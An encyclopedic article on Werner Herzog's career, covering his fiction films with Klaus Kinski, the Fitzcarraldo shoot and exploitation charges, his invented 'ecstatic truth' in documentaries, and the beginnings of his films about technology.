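# Werner Herzog: from New German Cinema to documentaries on technology

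## The fiction films, from Signs of Life to Bucking Fastard

Werner Herzog, born in Munich in 1942, is a German director, writer and occasional actor. The San Sebastián Festival credits him with around 80 films. He became famous in the 1970s and early 1980s for fiction films about men with impossible plans, above all *Aguirre, the Wrath of God* and *Fitzcarraldo*, and later reached a wider public with documentaries such as *Grizzly Man*. Venice gave him its Golden Lion for Lifetime Achievement in August 2025, and San Sebastián gave him its Donostia Award on 18 September 2026, when he was 84. In a statement that La Biennale di Venezia published in *Werner Herzog Golden Lion for Lifetime Achievement* (2025), he said he had just finished a documentary in Africa, was shooting a feature in Ireland and was developing an animated film, and ended with "I am not done yet". The feature shot in Ireland,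 *Bucking Fastard*, was ready in time for San Sebastián, where one of its actors, Orlando Bloom, handed him the award, as Wilkinson reported in *Werner Herzog honoured as San Sebastian opens* (2026).

### Early life and New German Cinema

When Herzog was two weeks old, an Allied air raid destroyed the house next door, and his mother took him to Sachrang, a remote village in the Bavarian Alps. The family had no running water or telephone, and he made his first phone call at 17. At 11 he learned that cinema existed, when a travelling projectionist came to the one-room school.

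By then he had been developing film projects for two years. Nobody would pay for them, so during his last years at school he worked night shifts as a welder in a steel factory and financed the first ones himself. He learned the basics of filmmaking from a few pages in an encyclopedia. He stole a 35 mm camera from the Munich film school, although he has said that he does not consider it theft, because he needed a tool to work with and had a sort of natural right to one. At 19 he started work on the short film *Herakles*. He also set up his own production company against professional advice, and Prospect's *Mr Infinite* (2023) reports that he thinks this the best decision he ever made.

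The film industry of the time served other young West Germans just as badly. It mostly made light comedies, musicals and *Heimatfilme* (sentimental stories set in the countryside), and in 1961 the judges of the national film prize found no domestic production worthy of it. In February 1962, 26 filmmakers at the short-film festival in Oberhausen signed a manifesto calling for a new German feature film. Critics use the name New German Cinema for the low-budget, director-led films that followed, made in West Germany from the 1960s to the early 1980s by Herzog, Rainer Werner Fassbinder, Wim Wenders, Volker Schlöndorff and others. The movement relied heavily on state subsidies, and from 1971 it had its own distributor, the Filmverlag der Autoren, which handled both *Aguirre* and *Fitzcarraldo*. Herzog fits the movement by generation and budget but less by subject, since he mostly worked abroad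 while Fassbinder kept returning to West German society.

### The first features and the films with Klaus Kinski

In Herzog's first feature, *Signs of Life* (1968), a wounded German soldier guards a munitions store on a Greek island during the Second World War. With nothing to do, he goes mad and fires rockets at the town. The film won a Silver Bear at the Berlin festival.

The madman in *Aguirre* (1972) is much more dangerous. Lope de Aguirre, a sixteenth-century Spanish soldier, takes over an expedition in search of El Dorado and leads it down the Amazon until hardly anyone is left alive. Herzog shot the film in Peru for about $370,000. In *The Enigma of Kaspar Hauser* (1974), a young man turns up in Nuremberg in 1828 after a childhood in a cellar, barely able to speak, and the townspeople set about educating him. The film won the Grand Prize of the Jury at Cannes. Herzog cast Bruno S.,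 an untrained actor who had spent years in mental institutions, as Kaspar and again as the lead in *Stroszek* (1977).

Herzog's method was in place by then. He uses no storyboards and improvises large parts of the script. He films in the real place, even when it is hard to reach, and casts local people alongside professional actors. For *Heart of Glass* (1976) he hypnotised the cast. According to an essay from the American film publisher Criterion, Herzog wants his films to include the debacles and lucky accidents that other directors save for the audio commentary. He often brings these about by taking cast and crew to places where something is bound to go wrong.

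Five of the films star Klaus Kinski, whom Herzog had met as a teenager when Kinski, then a struggling actor, lodged in the same boarding house as Herzog's family. Their next films after *Aguirre* were *Nosferatu the Vampyre* (1979), a remake of F. W. Murnau's silent film, and *Woyzeck* (1979), from Georg Büchner's play about a tormented soldier who kills the woman he lives with. *Fitzcarraldo* followed in 1982 and *Cobra Verde*, about a Brazilian bandit who goes to West Africa to trade in slaves, in 1987. Kinski had a rare screen presence, but he raged at everyone. During *Aguirre*, Herzog threatened to shoot him if he left the production. Herzog says that during *Fitzcarraldo* a local chief offered to kill Kinski for him, and that he declined because he needed Kinski to finish the film. He also used the hatred of Kinski in a scene where the ship's crew eats dinner with Indigenous men crowding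 around the table. Herzog says that real anger at Kinski contributed to the uproar.

Most of these stories come from Herzog. He retold them in *My Best Fiend* (1999), an affectionate documentary about Kinski made eight years after the actor's death, when Kinski could no longer give his side. In the film, Herzog revisits the old apartment and the jungle locations, and the actresses Eva Mattes and Claudia Cardinale remember Kinski as calmer than he is in Herzog's stories.

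### Hauling the ship in Fitzcarraldo

*Fitzcarraldo* grew out of one detail in the life of a Peruvian rubber baron, Carlos Fermín Fitzcarrald. In the 1890s he had a steamboat of about 30 tons dismantled, carried overland from one river to another and reassembled. The rest of his career did not interest Herzog, who thought him just another ugly businessman. In the film he becomes Brian Sweeney Fitzgerald, an Irishman in the river town of Iquitos who wants to build an opera house there. To pay for it, he leases a tract of rubber trees that nobody can reach, because rapids on its river cut it off from the Amazon. Above the rapids, a second river comes within a few hundred metres of the first, so Fitzgerald steams up the second and, with the help of the people who live there, drags his ship across the hill in between. They help because they want to appease the spirits of the rapids, and once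 the ship is over they cut it loose to do so, which ends his scheme. He sells the ship and, before handing it over, brings an opera company to Iquitos to sing on its deck.

Herzog changed the historical crossing by using a ship about ten times as heavy and having it go over in one piece. Criterion Channel's *Burden of Dreams* gives the weight as 320 tons, the usual figure. Thorpe gives 340 in *Herzog's Unfilmable Nightmare*, a 2007 account for the *Sunday Herald*, and Davis and Jenkins (1985) give 365 in *Fitzcarraldo*, a hostile article for the film journal *Jump Cut*.

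Herzog needed two attempts to find a hill. He first built a camp in northern Peru, near the border with Ecuador, on the land of the Aguaruna people. Aguaruna men burned it down in December 1979. Many months later he settled on a strip of land between the Urubamba and Camisea rivers, deep in the rainforest and far from Iquitos. Jason Robards, the original Fitzcarraldo, had shot about 40 percent of the film when he fell ill with amoebic dysentery, and his doctors forbade him to go back. Mick Jagger, who played his assistant, had to leave for a Rolling Stones tour. Herzog wrote Jagger's part out of the script because he thought any replacement would be an embarrassment, and for a while he considered playing the lead himself. In early 1981 he flew to Germany to calm his investors, who asked how he could continue. He told them that without the project he would be "a man without dreams". Then he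 hired Kinski and started again. People from Iquitos played several of the other parts, and the owner of a local restaurant played the ship's captain.

Herzog had bought two ships that looked alike so that he could film in different places and risk losing one. At the new site, workers cleared the forest from a slope of about 40 degrees. The crew rigged a block and tackle, a system of ropes and pulleys that multiplies pulling force but moves the load more slowly, and hundreds of Indigenous extras hauled on it. The finished film shows only muscle, pulleys and the ship's own anchor winch moving the ship, but a large bulldozer pulled as well. The bulldozer and the mud kept causing trouble. The Brazilian engineer in charge walked off the job, warning that people would die. Herzog carried on, and the ship went up little by little.

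Accounts differ on what happened at the top. In Thorpe's account, the river on the far side had dropped in a drought, so the ship sat on the summit waiting for the next rainy season, and a family with five children and two pigs moved in. Davis and Jenkins write that the ship slid back down the slope, but even they accept that it had climbed it. They describe how Herzog shows parts of the hull in shot after shot, until the viewer suspects a trick, and then offers a long shot of the whole ship on the hill as proof. Herzog would later call the goal of his work "ecstatic truth", a truth that film reaches through invention, but he wanted this one thing at the centre of an invented story to be real.

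Filming on the river was almost worse than filming on the hill. Herzog, Kinski and three cameramen were aboard when one of the ships went through the rapids and hit a rock face. Thorpe lists concussion and broken ribs among the cameramen's injuries. The impact also split open the hand of cameraman Thomas Mauch, and a doctor had to operate without anaesthetic. The production used a model for the most violent shots of the rapids, so the boast about doing without models is fully true only of the hill.

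An earlier emergency had used up the anaesthetic. During the drought, Amahuaca men had raided the camp and shot a man through the throat with an arrow. Another arrow hit his wife in the abdomen, and she needed eight hours of surgery on a kitchen table while Herzog held the torch. Two small planes crashed during the production; Thorpe counts five people critically injured, one of them paralysed. A young man drowned after taking a canoe without permission, and a few extras died of disease. A logger bitten by a snake cut off his own foot with a chainsaw to stop the venom.

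### The charge of exploitation

Davis and Jenkins accuse Herzog of treating the people of the Peruvian forest as the real Fitzcarrald had, by taking them far from home, making them drag a ship over a hill and paying them very little. At the first site, they write, the film crew walked into Aguaruna villages and tried to take control, and Herzog had soldiers fire over the heads of a village assembly. Some members of the tribal council went to jail. Reverse Shot's *Men on a Mission* more mildly attributes the burning of the camp to tension between Peru and Ecuador, which had filled the border with soldiers and made the Aguaruna suspicious of strangers. But others support the complaint of high-handedness. The anthropologist Michael F. Brown wrote in 1982 that Herzog got on with the Aguaruna until he began building on their land without consulting the council. PopMatters' *Burden of Dreams* notes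 that in the documentary of the same name, which the American filmmaker Les Blank shot during the production, a local leader objects that the filmmakers "never respected the authorities here".

At the second site, the charge concerns work and land. By Davis and Jenkins's count, nearly 1,000 people lived in barracks with poor food and few medical supplies, most of them hundreds of miles from their homes and gardens. They had no contract, and the official pay was about two dollars a day. The job took twice as long as Herzog had promised, six months for some of them. They had not understood that they would spend most of that time as labourers, clearing the slope and pulling the ship. Davis and Jenkins also blame Herzog for the arrow attack, because he had moved people into the territory of a group hostile to them. While men from the Ene river were away hauling, settlers from the mountains took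 the best land in their valley. Herzog had promised to help the extras obtain legal title to their land, but Davis and Jenkins dismiss this as a promise he had no power to keep.

Herzog rejects the accusation. He says that none of the injuries came directly from the production, and points out that the camp had a doctor, whom the extras would not otherwise have had. When the rumours wore him down, he asked Amnesty International to come and look. He says in his published conversations with the writer Paul Cronin that Amnesty's report contains no evidence of exploitation. Thorpe sides with Herzog and says the campaigners are wrong, but doesn't explain how he knows.

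The evidence favours Herzog on the gravest suspicion, that the haul itself killed people. The film shows workers trapped under the hull, apparently dead, but footage from the set shows the same men jumping up and laughing after the shot. None of the deaths that Thorpe or Davis and Jenkins record happened on the slope. The Amnesty report would be his best defence on the other charges, but the account of its contents comes from him. Davis and Jenkins's article is also weakened by their fury and their failure to name a witness to the soldiers' shots. They end by noting that Herzog was by then working in Australia and asking whether anyone had warned the Aboriginal people. Still, much of their case concerns consent, pay and lost land, which the presence of a camp doctor does not address.

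### Burden of Dreams and the two diaries

Blank's film is the main visual record of all this, and both sides have found fault with it. When Blank showed it at a university in Lima in September 1983, Davis and Jenkins report, the audience thought it a whitewash. Many of them were anthropologists who had worked with the Campa-Ashaninka, the people who supplied many of the extras, and they knew that Blank had spent only three months of the two-year shoot in Peru. TCM's *Burden of Dreams* quotes Herzog as saying that the documentary had "nothing to do with the shooting of this strange movie". He meant this partly as praise. Blank was more interested in what the extras were cooking than in the film crew, which Herzog called a justifiable perspective.

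Les Blank's documentary about the making of *Fitzcarraldo* is an unflattering portrait of Herzog. He tells the camera that he belongs in a lunatic asylum, and that even if he gets the ship over the mountain, nobody will ever convince him to be happy about it. In the most famous scene he denounces the jungle as a place of "overwhelming and collective murder", and Blank then cuts to pretty plants and animals. The critic Paul Arthur, in Criterion's *Burden of Dreams*, reads the cut as a flat contradiction of Herzog by a man who did not believe in the cult of the mad genius. Herzog had first made the speech in a canoe with no camera running. Blank liked it so much that he arranged an interview in which a colleague steered Herzog back to the subject. Blank thought the result was sad until test audiences laughed, and he then recut the film to suit the laughter.

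Herzog published his own record, a diary, as *Conquest of the Useless* in 2004, and an English translation followed in 2009. The title comes from his name for himself, conquistador of the useless, which he used because he believed that nobody had ever moved a ship like this and that nobody would need to again. Reviewers have valued the book both as a document and as literature. It is limited as evidence in the dispute because Herzog is both its author and the accused, and he let more than twenty years pass before he allowed anyone to read it.

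Herzog had kept an earlier diary in the winter of 1974, after hearing that Lotte Eisner, a film writer in Paris and a mentor of his, was gravely ill. He set out from Munich on foot, convinced that she would not die if he walked. The walk took three weeks, and his notes from it became *Of Walking in Ice*. Eisner survived, and years later, by Herzog's account, she told him that she was tired of life but still under his spell, and asked him to lift it. He did, and she died eight days later. Like the films, both books are about a man who sets himself an enormous physical task for reasons that make sense mainly to him.

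### The later fiction

*Fitzcarraldo* won Herzog the prize for best director at Cannes in 1982. Despite its reputation as a folly, it had a modest budget and made a profit, according to Criterion. After *Cobra Verde* he turned increasingly to documentaries, and his later fiction films had bigger stars and easier shoots. Nicolas Cage gives an unrestrained performance as a drug-addicted detective in *Bad Lieutenant: Port of Call New Orleans* (2009), a reworking of a 1992 American police film. Nicole Kidman plays the explorer Gertrude Bell in *Queen of the Desert* (2015). According to Criterion's essay, the films of this period are far less adventurous than the early ones.

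*Bucking Fastard* premiered in competition at Venice in September 2026, where Herzog also spoke about AI. The film draws on a story he had thought about for decades. In the early 1980s the British press eagerly covered Freda and Greta Chaplin, twin sisters from Yorkshire who were briefly locked up for harassing a lorry driver they had fallen for. Herzog moves the case to present-day Ireland and casts the sisters Rooney and Kate Mara as Jean and Joan Holbrooke, who speak in unison, have the same dreams and love the same neighbour (Bloom). He drops them, they take revenge, and a court orders them to keep away from him. A patient social worker tries to teach them to open a tin of sardines separately. In the last part, they live with an aunt in the country and start digging a tunnel through a mountain by hand, looking for a land where they will find love.

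The reviews were mixed. BFI's *Bucking Fastard* (2026) rates the film as probably Herzog's best fiction feature since his comeback in the 2000s and likes the tunnel section best, finding it the most absurd and most meaningful part. Several of the critics in Criterion's late-September round-up, *Werner Herzog’s Bucking Fastard*, enjoyed the Maras more than the plot. Bilge Ebiri of *Vulture* thought the film should have been stranger and wished the younger Herzog had made it. Croll (2026), in *'Bucking Fastard' Review*, was harsher. He points out that the sisters become curiosities in the digital media and that Herzog has himself been an internet joke for twenty years, but complains that Herzog does nothing with the parallel.

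## The documentaries and the argument over invented truth

Herzog made documentaries from the start. *The Flying Doctors of East Africa* came out in 1969, a year after his first feature. *Land of Silence and Darkness* (1971) follows Fini Straubinger, a deaf and blind woman, and *The Great Ecstasy of Woodcarver Steiner* (1974) is about a Swiss champion in ski-flying, which is ski-jumping from the largest hills. But he concentrated on fiction at first, directing eleven fiction features between 1968 and 1987. Between *Cobra Verde* (1987) and *Invincible* (2001), he made at least nine documentaries and only one fiction feature, *Scream of Stone* (1991).

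Eric Ames's study of the documentaries, *Ferocious reality* (2012), put Herzog's total at almost sixty films, roughly half of them documentaries. He has made only four fiction features since then, so documentaries are now well ahead. Money may have been a factor. Criterion's essay lists, among the "somewhat true" clichés about Herzog, that he had to make documentaries because nobody trusted him with a feature budget. The public was slow to notice the shift. The Arts Fuse's *Director Werner Herzog Captures Ferocious Reality* dates the renaissance of his non-fiction to *Grizzly Man* in 2005, when he had already been making mostly documentaries for well over a decade.

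Herzog does not accept the division between documentary and fiction. Paste quotes him calling *Fitzcarraldo* his best documentary and *Little Dieter Needs to Fly* (1997) his best feature. The joke has some truth in it, because the ship really did go up the hill, and he was already making things up in his documentaries in 1971. O'Donoghue (2013) points out that Herzog invented Straubinger's memory of watching ski-jumpers before she lost her sight.

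### The Minnesota Declaration and its addendum

Herzog did not set out a theory of all this until 1999. Fraser, in *At the Heart of Werner Herzog’s Brilliance, an Uncomfortable Relationship with Truth*, says that it came to him after a sleepless transatlantic flight, when he had been watching an inept nature film and some porn on television. On 30 April, at the Walker Art Center in Minneapolis, he read out twelve numbered points, now known as the Minnesota Declaration, before a public conversation with the critic Roger Ebert.

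Herzog objected to cinéma vérité, a kind of documentary that records events as they happen and avoids staging. In *Werner Herzog Reads His Minnesota Declaration*, Herzog (1999) says that it confuses fact with truth and reaches only "the truth of accountants". He argues that there is a deeper "poetic, ecstatic truth", which a filmmaker can reach "only through fabrication and imagination and stylization". He mocks an unnamed vérité director for saying that anyone can find truth by taking a camera and trying to be honest, and compares him to a night watchman at the Supreme Court who thinks one law would be enough, that the bad guys should go to jail. Herzog also concedes that facts can be so bizarre that their truth seems unbelievable. He then drifts from the argument, calling tourism a sin, remarking that glaciers fart, and describing life in the oceans as such hell that some species, including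 ours, fled on to land.

Herzog argued the case more fully in a 2007 lecture in Milan, which he has put on his website in *Works by Werner Herzog*. If facts were all that mattered, he says, the purest truth would be in the telephone book, where every entry is correct and every Schmidt would confirm the name. He connects the word "ecstatic" with Longinus, the ancient author of a treatise on the sublime, who wrote that great speech carries its hearers out of themselves instead of persuading them. Herzog thinks that a film can do the same for rare moments, and that the viewer then completes the truth in his own soul. The telephone book example is funny but proves less than he wants. A list of names is dull because it leaves out nearly everything about the people on it, and a patient observer could supply much of that without inventing anything.

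In the lecture, Herzog describes how he pursued the land claim from the *Fitzcarraldo* shoot, a promise that Davis and Jenkins thought he had no power to keep. He says that he hired a surveyor to map the territory of the Machiguenga, who supplied most of his extras there, and took two of their delegates to see Peru's president. The Machiguenga had only hearsay to show that the land was theirs, so he cited a 1916 case from the Gold Coast in which a colonial court had accepted hearsay as evidence. By his account, the president gave in and the Machiguenga now hold the title. This answers the charge of exploitation better than the camp doctor does, although it again rests on his word. Afterwards the delegates, whose village doubted that the ocean existed, waded into the Pacific, tasted it and took a sealed bottle of it home as proof. Herzog tells this as a parable of truth, but it also shows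 that the two men wanted physical evidence.

In 2017 the Walker asked Herzog to revisit the declaration in light of "alternative facts", the phrase President Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway had used to defend false claims about the crowd at his inauguration. Herzog's six additional points appear in Walker Art Center's *Werner Herzog Makes Trump-Era Addition to His Minnesota Declaration* (2017). He grants that the phrase has given the question of truth "an unexpected urgency" and that facts have "normative power", but he retracts nothing. He argues that the Manhattan phone directory has four million correct entries, yet nobody learns from it why Jonathan Smith cries into his pillow at night. He accuses people who call rearranged facts a lie of "shallow thinking". He ends with Michelangelo's *Pietà*, in which Jesus is 33 and his mother 17, and asks whether Michelangelo is defrauding us. Michelangelo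 obviously isn't, but people watch documentaries to find out what happened, and they don't go to a marble statue to find out how old Mary was. Herzog also offers no test for telling a poet's invention from a politician's.

### Pascal, the doors and the crocodiles

*Lessons of Darkness* (1992) shows the oil fields of Kuwait, which retreating Iraqi troops had set on fire. It opens with a sentence credited to the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal: "The collapse of the stellar universe will occur—like creation—in grandiose splendor." Herzog wrote the sentence himself, and says he wanted to lift the audience to a great height before the first image and keep it there until the end. The film doesn't disclose this, so viewers would have to know Pascal very well or have read one of Herzog's admissions. He has admitted it several times, usually adding that Pascal could not have put it better.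 According to the Santa Barbara Independent, he repeats both the admission and the boast in his latest book, *The Future of Truth*.

The false epigraph does little harm, but a later scene in the film is more troublesome. A firefighter sets light to a gushing well, and Herzog says in voice-over that the men have gone mad and cannot imagine life without fire. As he told Cronin in *Herzog on Herzog*, they actually lit it because the oil had formed a lake that was spreading towards other burning wells, and it would have been more dangerous if those had ignited it. Herzog's defence is that the film is science fiction, narrated as if by aliens who have landed on a ruined planet and do not understand what they see. An attentive viewer can work that out from the narration, but not why the men really lit the well. When the film opened in Berlin, people threatened him and spat at him because they thought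 he had made horror beautiful, not because the film was inaccurate. He called them cretins and said that Dante, Goya and Bosch had done the same.

*Little Dieter Needs to Fly* is about Dieter Dengler, who grew up in the Black Forest during the Second World War, emigrated to America at 18 and became a Navy pilot. He was shot down over Laos in 1966, tortured and starved, and he escaped through the jungle. Early in the film he arrives at his house in California and opens and shuts the door again and again to make sure that he is not locked in. Herzog has freely admitted that the ritual was his idea. It makes a former prisoner's fear of confinement visible, but viewers had no way of knowing that Dengler did not normally do it. Slant Magazine's critic took it as Dengler's own behaviour, a man savouring the privilege of opening a door at will.

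Herzog also supplied the image of death as a jellyfish, which Dengler presents as his own. "I found it for him", Herzog told Ebert (1998) in *Herzog Finds Truth Beyond Fact*.

*Cave of Forgotten Dreams* (2010), about the prehistoric paintings in the Chauvet cave in southern France, ends with a postscript set in a tropical greenhouse near a nuclear power plant. Herzog says in the narration that warm water from the reactors heats the greenhouse, that crocodiles thrive there, and that, "not surprisingly", some are mutant albinos. He adds that they may soon reach the cave, and asks what they will make of the paintings. According to O’Key's *Postscript, Posthuman*, the animals are alligators, and the "brooding jungle" is a family attraction. Radiation did not cause the albinism, which is more common in captivity than in the wild. Herzog's point is that we may understand the cave painters no better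 than a reptile would. In Dazed Digital's *Werner Herzog’s Cave of Forgotten Dreams*, he said that we also cannot know how people twenty generations from now will see us.

He insists that nobody could be fooled. In Documentary magazine's *In the Middle of Things*, an interview from April 2026, he calls the ending so outrageous that the audience must notice it has entered "this realm of sheer poetry". The Playlist's *Werner Herzog Fesses Up To The Fake “Mutated” Albino Crocodiles* reports that he told the comedian Stephen Colbert on television in 2011 that it was a wild science-fiction fantasy. He is about half right. Everyone can tell that the idea of reptiles visiting the cave to look at the art is invented. But the greenhouse and the power plant are real, and he describes them in the same voice he has used for the paintings for an hour and a half, so a viewer could easily believe that a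 French reactor had produced white crocodiles.

### Grizzly Man

Timothy Treadwell, a failed actor and former alcoholic, spent thirteen summers living unarmed among Alaska's grizzly bears and filmed himself there. In October 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend, Amie Huguenard. He left about 100 hours of footage, according to KQED, and Herzog built *Grizzly Man* around it, adding interviews and his own narration.

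Herzog worked very fast, with four editors, Documentary magazine reported at the time. They mainly looked for passages in which Treadwell talks to the camera. Most of the footage showed cubs with their mothers and bears catching salmon. Herzog estimated that there were perhaps 50 hours of this, enough for a very fine nature film. Treadwell had thought he was making films about bears, but Herzog wanted "a film of human nature" and made Treadwell its subject.

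Treadwell invented things too. He liked to give the impression that he was alone with the bears, and Huguenard hardly appears in his footage. Herzog is very good at the accountant's work of checking such facts. He picks out a shot of Treadwell that is plainly hand-held, so somebody else must have been holding the camera. He also establishes why the couple were there so late in the year. They had already left for the season when Treadwell quarrelled with an airline employee, cancelled the flight home and went back. By then most of the bears he knew were hibernating. He was killed by a bear he didn't know, which he had probably filmed a few hours earlier.

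During the attack, Treadwell's camera was running with the lens cap on. It recorded six minutes of sound, according to Electric Literature's *Werner Herzog Is Our Witness*. Herzog does not play the recording in *Grizzly Man*. He listens through headphones in front of Jewel Palovak, a close friend of Treadwell's who has the tape, while the camera films her watching him. Then he tells her that she must never listen to it and should destroy it. A pathologist describes elsewhere in the film what can be heard on the tape, but withholding the sound is still the film's most restrained decision. It is also very effective, since most people who have seen the film remember the tape even though they never heard it.

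Herzog argues with Treadwell openly. Treadwell believed in a natural harmony that people had spoiled, and thought the bears were his friends. Over a close-up of a bear's face, Herzog says that he sees no kinship there, only "the overwhelming indifference of nature", and that the common denominator of the universe is "chaos, hostility and murder". Indifference and hostility are not quite the same, since hostility implies ill will. Herzog held this view before Treadwell's death, and had said much the same about the jungle in *Burden of Dreams* more than twenty years earlier. He tells the audience that this is his opinion and where it differs from Treadwell's, but he gives them no such notice about the quotation he invented and attributed to Pascal.

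It is harder to say whether Herzog is fair to Treadwell, who, like Kinski in *My Best Fiend*, was already dead and could not answer him. Fraser, a former BBC commissioning editor who once worked with Herzog, finds the film compassionate, but he reports a friend's view that Herzog thinks Treadwell is merely a fool and only pretends to admire his boldness. According to Slant Magazine's *Sans Verité*, Ames sees the two men as entangled, so that the harder Herzog tries to distance himself from another filmmaker who went into the wilderness and filmed himself, the more the film becomes about Herzog.

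### Antarctica, Chauvet and the Angolan highlands

*Encounters at the End of the World* (2007) brought Herzog his first Oscar nomination. He went to Antarctica mainly to find out what sort of people end up there. The film begins under the ice with a marine biologist, among animals that make alien noises. A tribute in Museum of the Moving Image's *A Pinewood Dialogue with Werner Herzog and Jonathan Demme* (2020) also recalls musicians playing guitars and banjos on the roof of a hut. Herzog said in the 2026 interview that the film should never be shown in an IMAX cinema, because it is about meeting very intense human beings, "a separate species of what we are".

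In *Cave of Forgotten Dreams* he was looking for the beginnings of that species' inner life. Cavers found the Chauvet paintings in 1994, behind an entrance that had been sealed for more than 20,000 years, and some of the pictures are about 32,000 years old. The authorities allowed him four hours a day for five days. He had planned an ordinary film, but one look at the cave convinced him that it had to be in 3D, so the crew built their own camera from two matchbox-sized units. Herzog asks Jean-Michel Geneste, the director of research, whether the modern human soul began here. Geneste answers more soberly that people adapt to their surroundings partly by recording memories on hard things such as walls and bones, and that pictures let them communicate with the future. The subject was personal for Herzog, who at 12 saw a book with a horse from the Lascaux cave on its cover and worked for two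 months to buy it. He was afraid that somebody else would get there first, because he didn't realize there were other copies.

*Ghost Elephants* (2025) follows Steve Boyes, a scientist who has spent years looking for an elephant herd in the highlands of Angola that people had long thought extinct. Herzog had not planned to make the film. A South African team had been filming for some time without settling on an approach, and he came to help and took over on the first day, as he told Danner in *Conversation*. The area is about the size of England and has no roads or villages. To reach it, the party drove for seven days, rode motorcycles for 150 miles, carrying them through rivers, and walked the last 50 kilometres. A local king had to ask the spirits for permission. The film contains perhaps a minute of wildlife. Herzog is more interested in whether Boyes should want to succeed, and asks whether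 it would not have been better if Captain Ahab had never found Moby Dick and had gone on searching.

### Invented words for real people

The critic Ian Buruma, who admires Herzog, asks about *Little Dieter Needs to Fly*, "If so much is invented, how do we know what is true?" He suggests that perhaps Dengler was never shot down, or never existed. Fraser, who quotes him, replies that Dengler did exist and did suffer, and that Herzog captured his experience. Fraser is right, but he can be sure only because of other sources, such as Dengler's press conference after his rescue in 1966 and his 1979 autobiography, so the film's credibility depends on the kind of fact that Herzog looks down on.

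Viewers without such sources do make mistakes, and once they know that a director invents things, they can also stop believing in people who exist. For *Bells from the Deep* (1993), about faith and superstition in Russia, Herzog wanted pilgrims crawling over a frozen lake to glimpse a holy city at the bottom. There were none in winter, so he hired two drunks, one of whom fell asleep with his face on the ice and looked as if he were deep in meditation. But Vissarion, the former policeman in the film who believes that he is Jesus, was real. Ebert, who was friendly with Herzog and knew his habits, told his readers in 1998 that the Russian Jesuses "were made up".

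Another question is how Herzog's inventions affect the people on screen. For *The White Diamond* (2004), he had a beautiful shot of a waterfall seen through a drop of water, which he hated as kitsch but could not give up. His solution was to ask a local man on camera whether he could see a whole universe in a single drop. Herzog also wrote the man's puzzled reply, as he admitted to a Sundance audience, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *German director blurs real and fake*. Herzog is making fun of himself, since he thinks the question is stupid, but the audience laughs at an exchange that the other man did not write. O'Donoghue objects to something similar in *Little Dieter*. The local people Herzog hired to play Dengler's captors never speak, and when Dengler acts out how a guard cut off a thief's finger, he has to reassure the wincing extra that it is only a movie.

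In his conversations with Cronin, Herzog answers the charge of cheating by saying that it only looks like cheating. He argues that nobody should watch *Bells from the Deep* for facts about Russia, just as nobody reads a Hölderlin poem about a storm in the Alps as a weather report from 1802. He says that Russians think the scene on the ice is the best in the film, and still love it when he tells them the pilgrims were drunks. To him, the whole country is secretly searching for that sunken city, and the drunks express this better than any real pilgrim could.

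Eric Ames gives Herzog more support than most scholars do. In UW Today's *Eric Ames new book focuses on filmmaker Werner Herzog* (2013), he said that every documentary stylises its material and that Herzog differs from other directors only in degree. Herzog also flaunts his inventions in interviews, and he had given more than 800 by then, so confessing has become part of his performance. Ames found this awkward and could not start his book until he had separated his own language about the films from Herzog's.

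Herzog's openness counts in his favour, but he is open in interviews, so people who have only seen the films do not know about the doors and the drunks. The comparison with Hölderlin also suits a mood or an epigraph much better than a named man's habits. The Washington Examiner's *Werner Herzog's types of truth* accepts that Herzog has no time for Holocaust deniers and does not excuse falsehood in general, but asks how anyone is to tell a harmless fabrication from a harmful one. It compares him with Bruce Chatwin, whose novel he adapted as *Cobra Verde*, and argues that Chatwin's *In Patagonia* would have been just as great a book if Chatwin had treated the lives of real people in it with more care. The same could be said of *Little Dieter*, which would have been just as good with a line in the credits about the doors.

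### The Twilight World and the memoir

Herzog did include such a line in *The Twilight World*, a short novel that appeared in English in 2022. It is about Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer whom Herzog had met in Tokyo in the 1990s. Onoda went on fighting the Second World War on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974 because he did not believe it had ended. A note at the front warns that most of the details are correct and some are not, and that Herzog was after something other than accuracy. Even with this warning, the novel stays so close to Onoda's view of the war that it leaves little room for that of the islanders, about thirty of whom he and his men killed over the years.

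The memoir, *Every Man for Himself and God Against All*, came out in German the same year and takes its name from the original title of *The Enigma of Kaspar Hauser*. Herzog had already told many of its stories in decades of interviews, and he is often the only witness. Cronin (2022) vouches for his memory, recalling that while Herzog was acting in a Tom Cruise film in Pittsburgh, he drove into the countryside and went straight to a house where he had stayed for a few months fifty years before. That is an impressive memory for a place, but it doesn't show that he accurately remembers conversations, such as what Lotte Eisner said before she died.

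Ebert faced this problem in 1998, when Herzog told him about a plane that crashed in the Peruvian jungle. Herzog said he had bribed a clerk with 20 dollars for a seat on it but didn't get one. In the same article, Ebert told his readers that the jellyfish was Herzog's idea, and he ended by asking himself whether the plane story was true. "I believe him", he wrote. Readers of the memoir need the same trust up to its last page, where it breaks off mid-sentence. Herzog explains that a hummingbird shot towards him as he was writing, and he decided to stop there.

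## The films about the internet and the brain

Herzog's three main films about technology all began as other people's ideas. The telephone company AT&T commissioned *From One Second to the Next* (2013), a 35-minute documentary about texting while driving. NetScout, which sells tools for monitoring computer networks, wanted some short films, but the project became a feature, *Lo and Behold, Reveries of the Connected World* (2016). The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste proposed *Theater of Thought* (2022) to him in December 2020. Herzog was an unlikely choice for these subjects. In 2016 he told PBS News Hour that he used the internet for email and sometimes for maps, and had no mobile phone because he wanted time to think and to eat with people at his kitchen table.

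The AT&T film is the simplest of the three. The New Republic observed that Herzog keeps the camera on people who lost someone because a driver was distracted, not on the technology. The film did very well on YouTube, which made him more willing to listen when NetScout approached him.

### NetScout's three requests

In 2015 NetScout was rebranding after several acquisitions, and few people outside its industry had heard of it. Its marketing chief, Jim McNiel, was working with the advertising agency Pereira & O'Dell. The agency's creative director, Dave Arnold, told the trade magazine *shots* (2016) that they first wanted to tell stories about the people who guard networks, whom he had come to see as "almost superheroes".

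Herzog refused at once. In Time's *Werner Herzog on Why You’ll Never Find Him on Facebook or Twitter*, he explained that he thought NetScout wanted an advertisement, and that he does not make them because he does not want to be an accomplice of consumerism. NetScout assured him that it wanted something else, and he came to see the company as the sponsor of an art project. He compared the arrangement to opera, saying that Pavarotti is not advertising the opera's sponsor when he sings Verdi.

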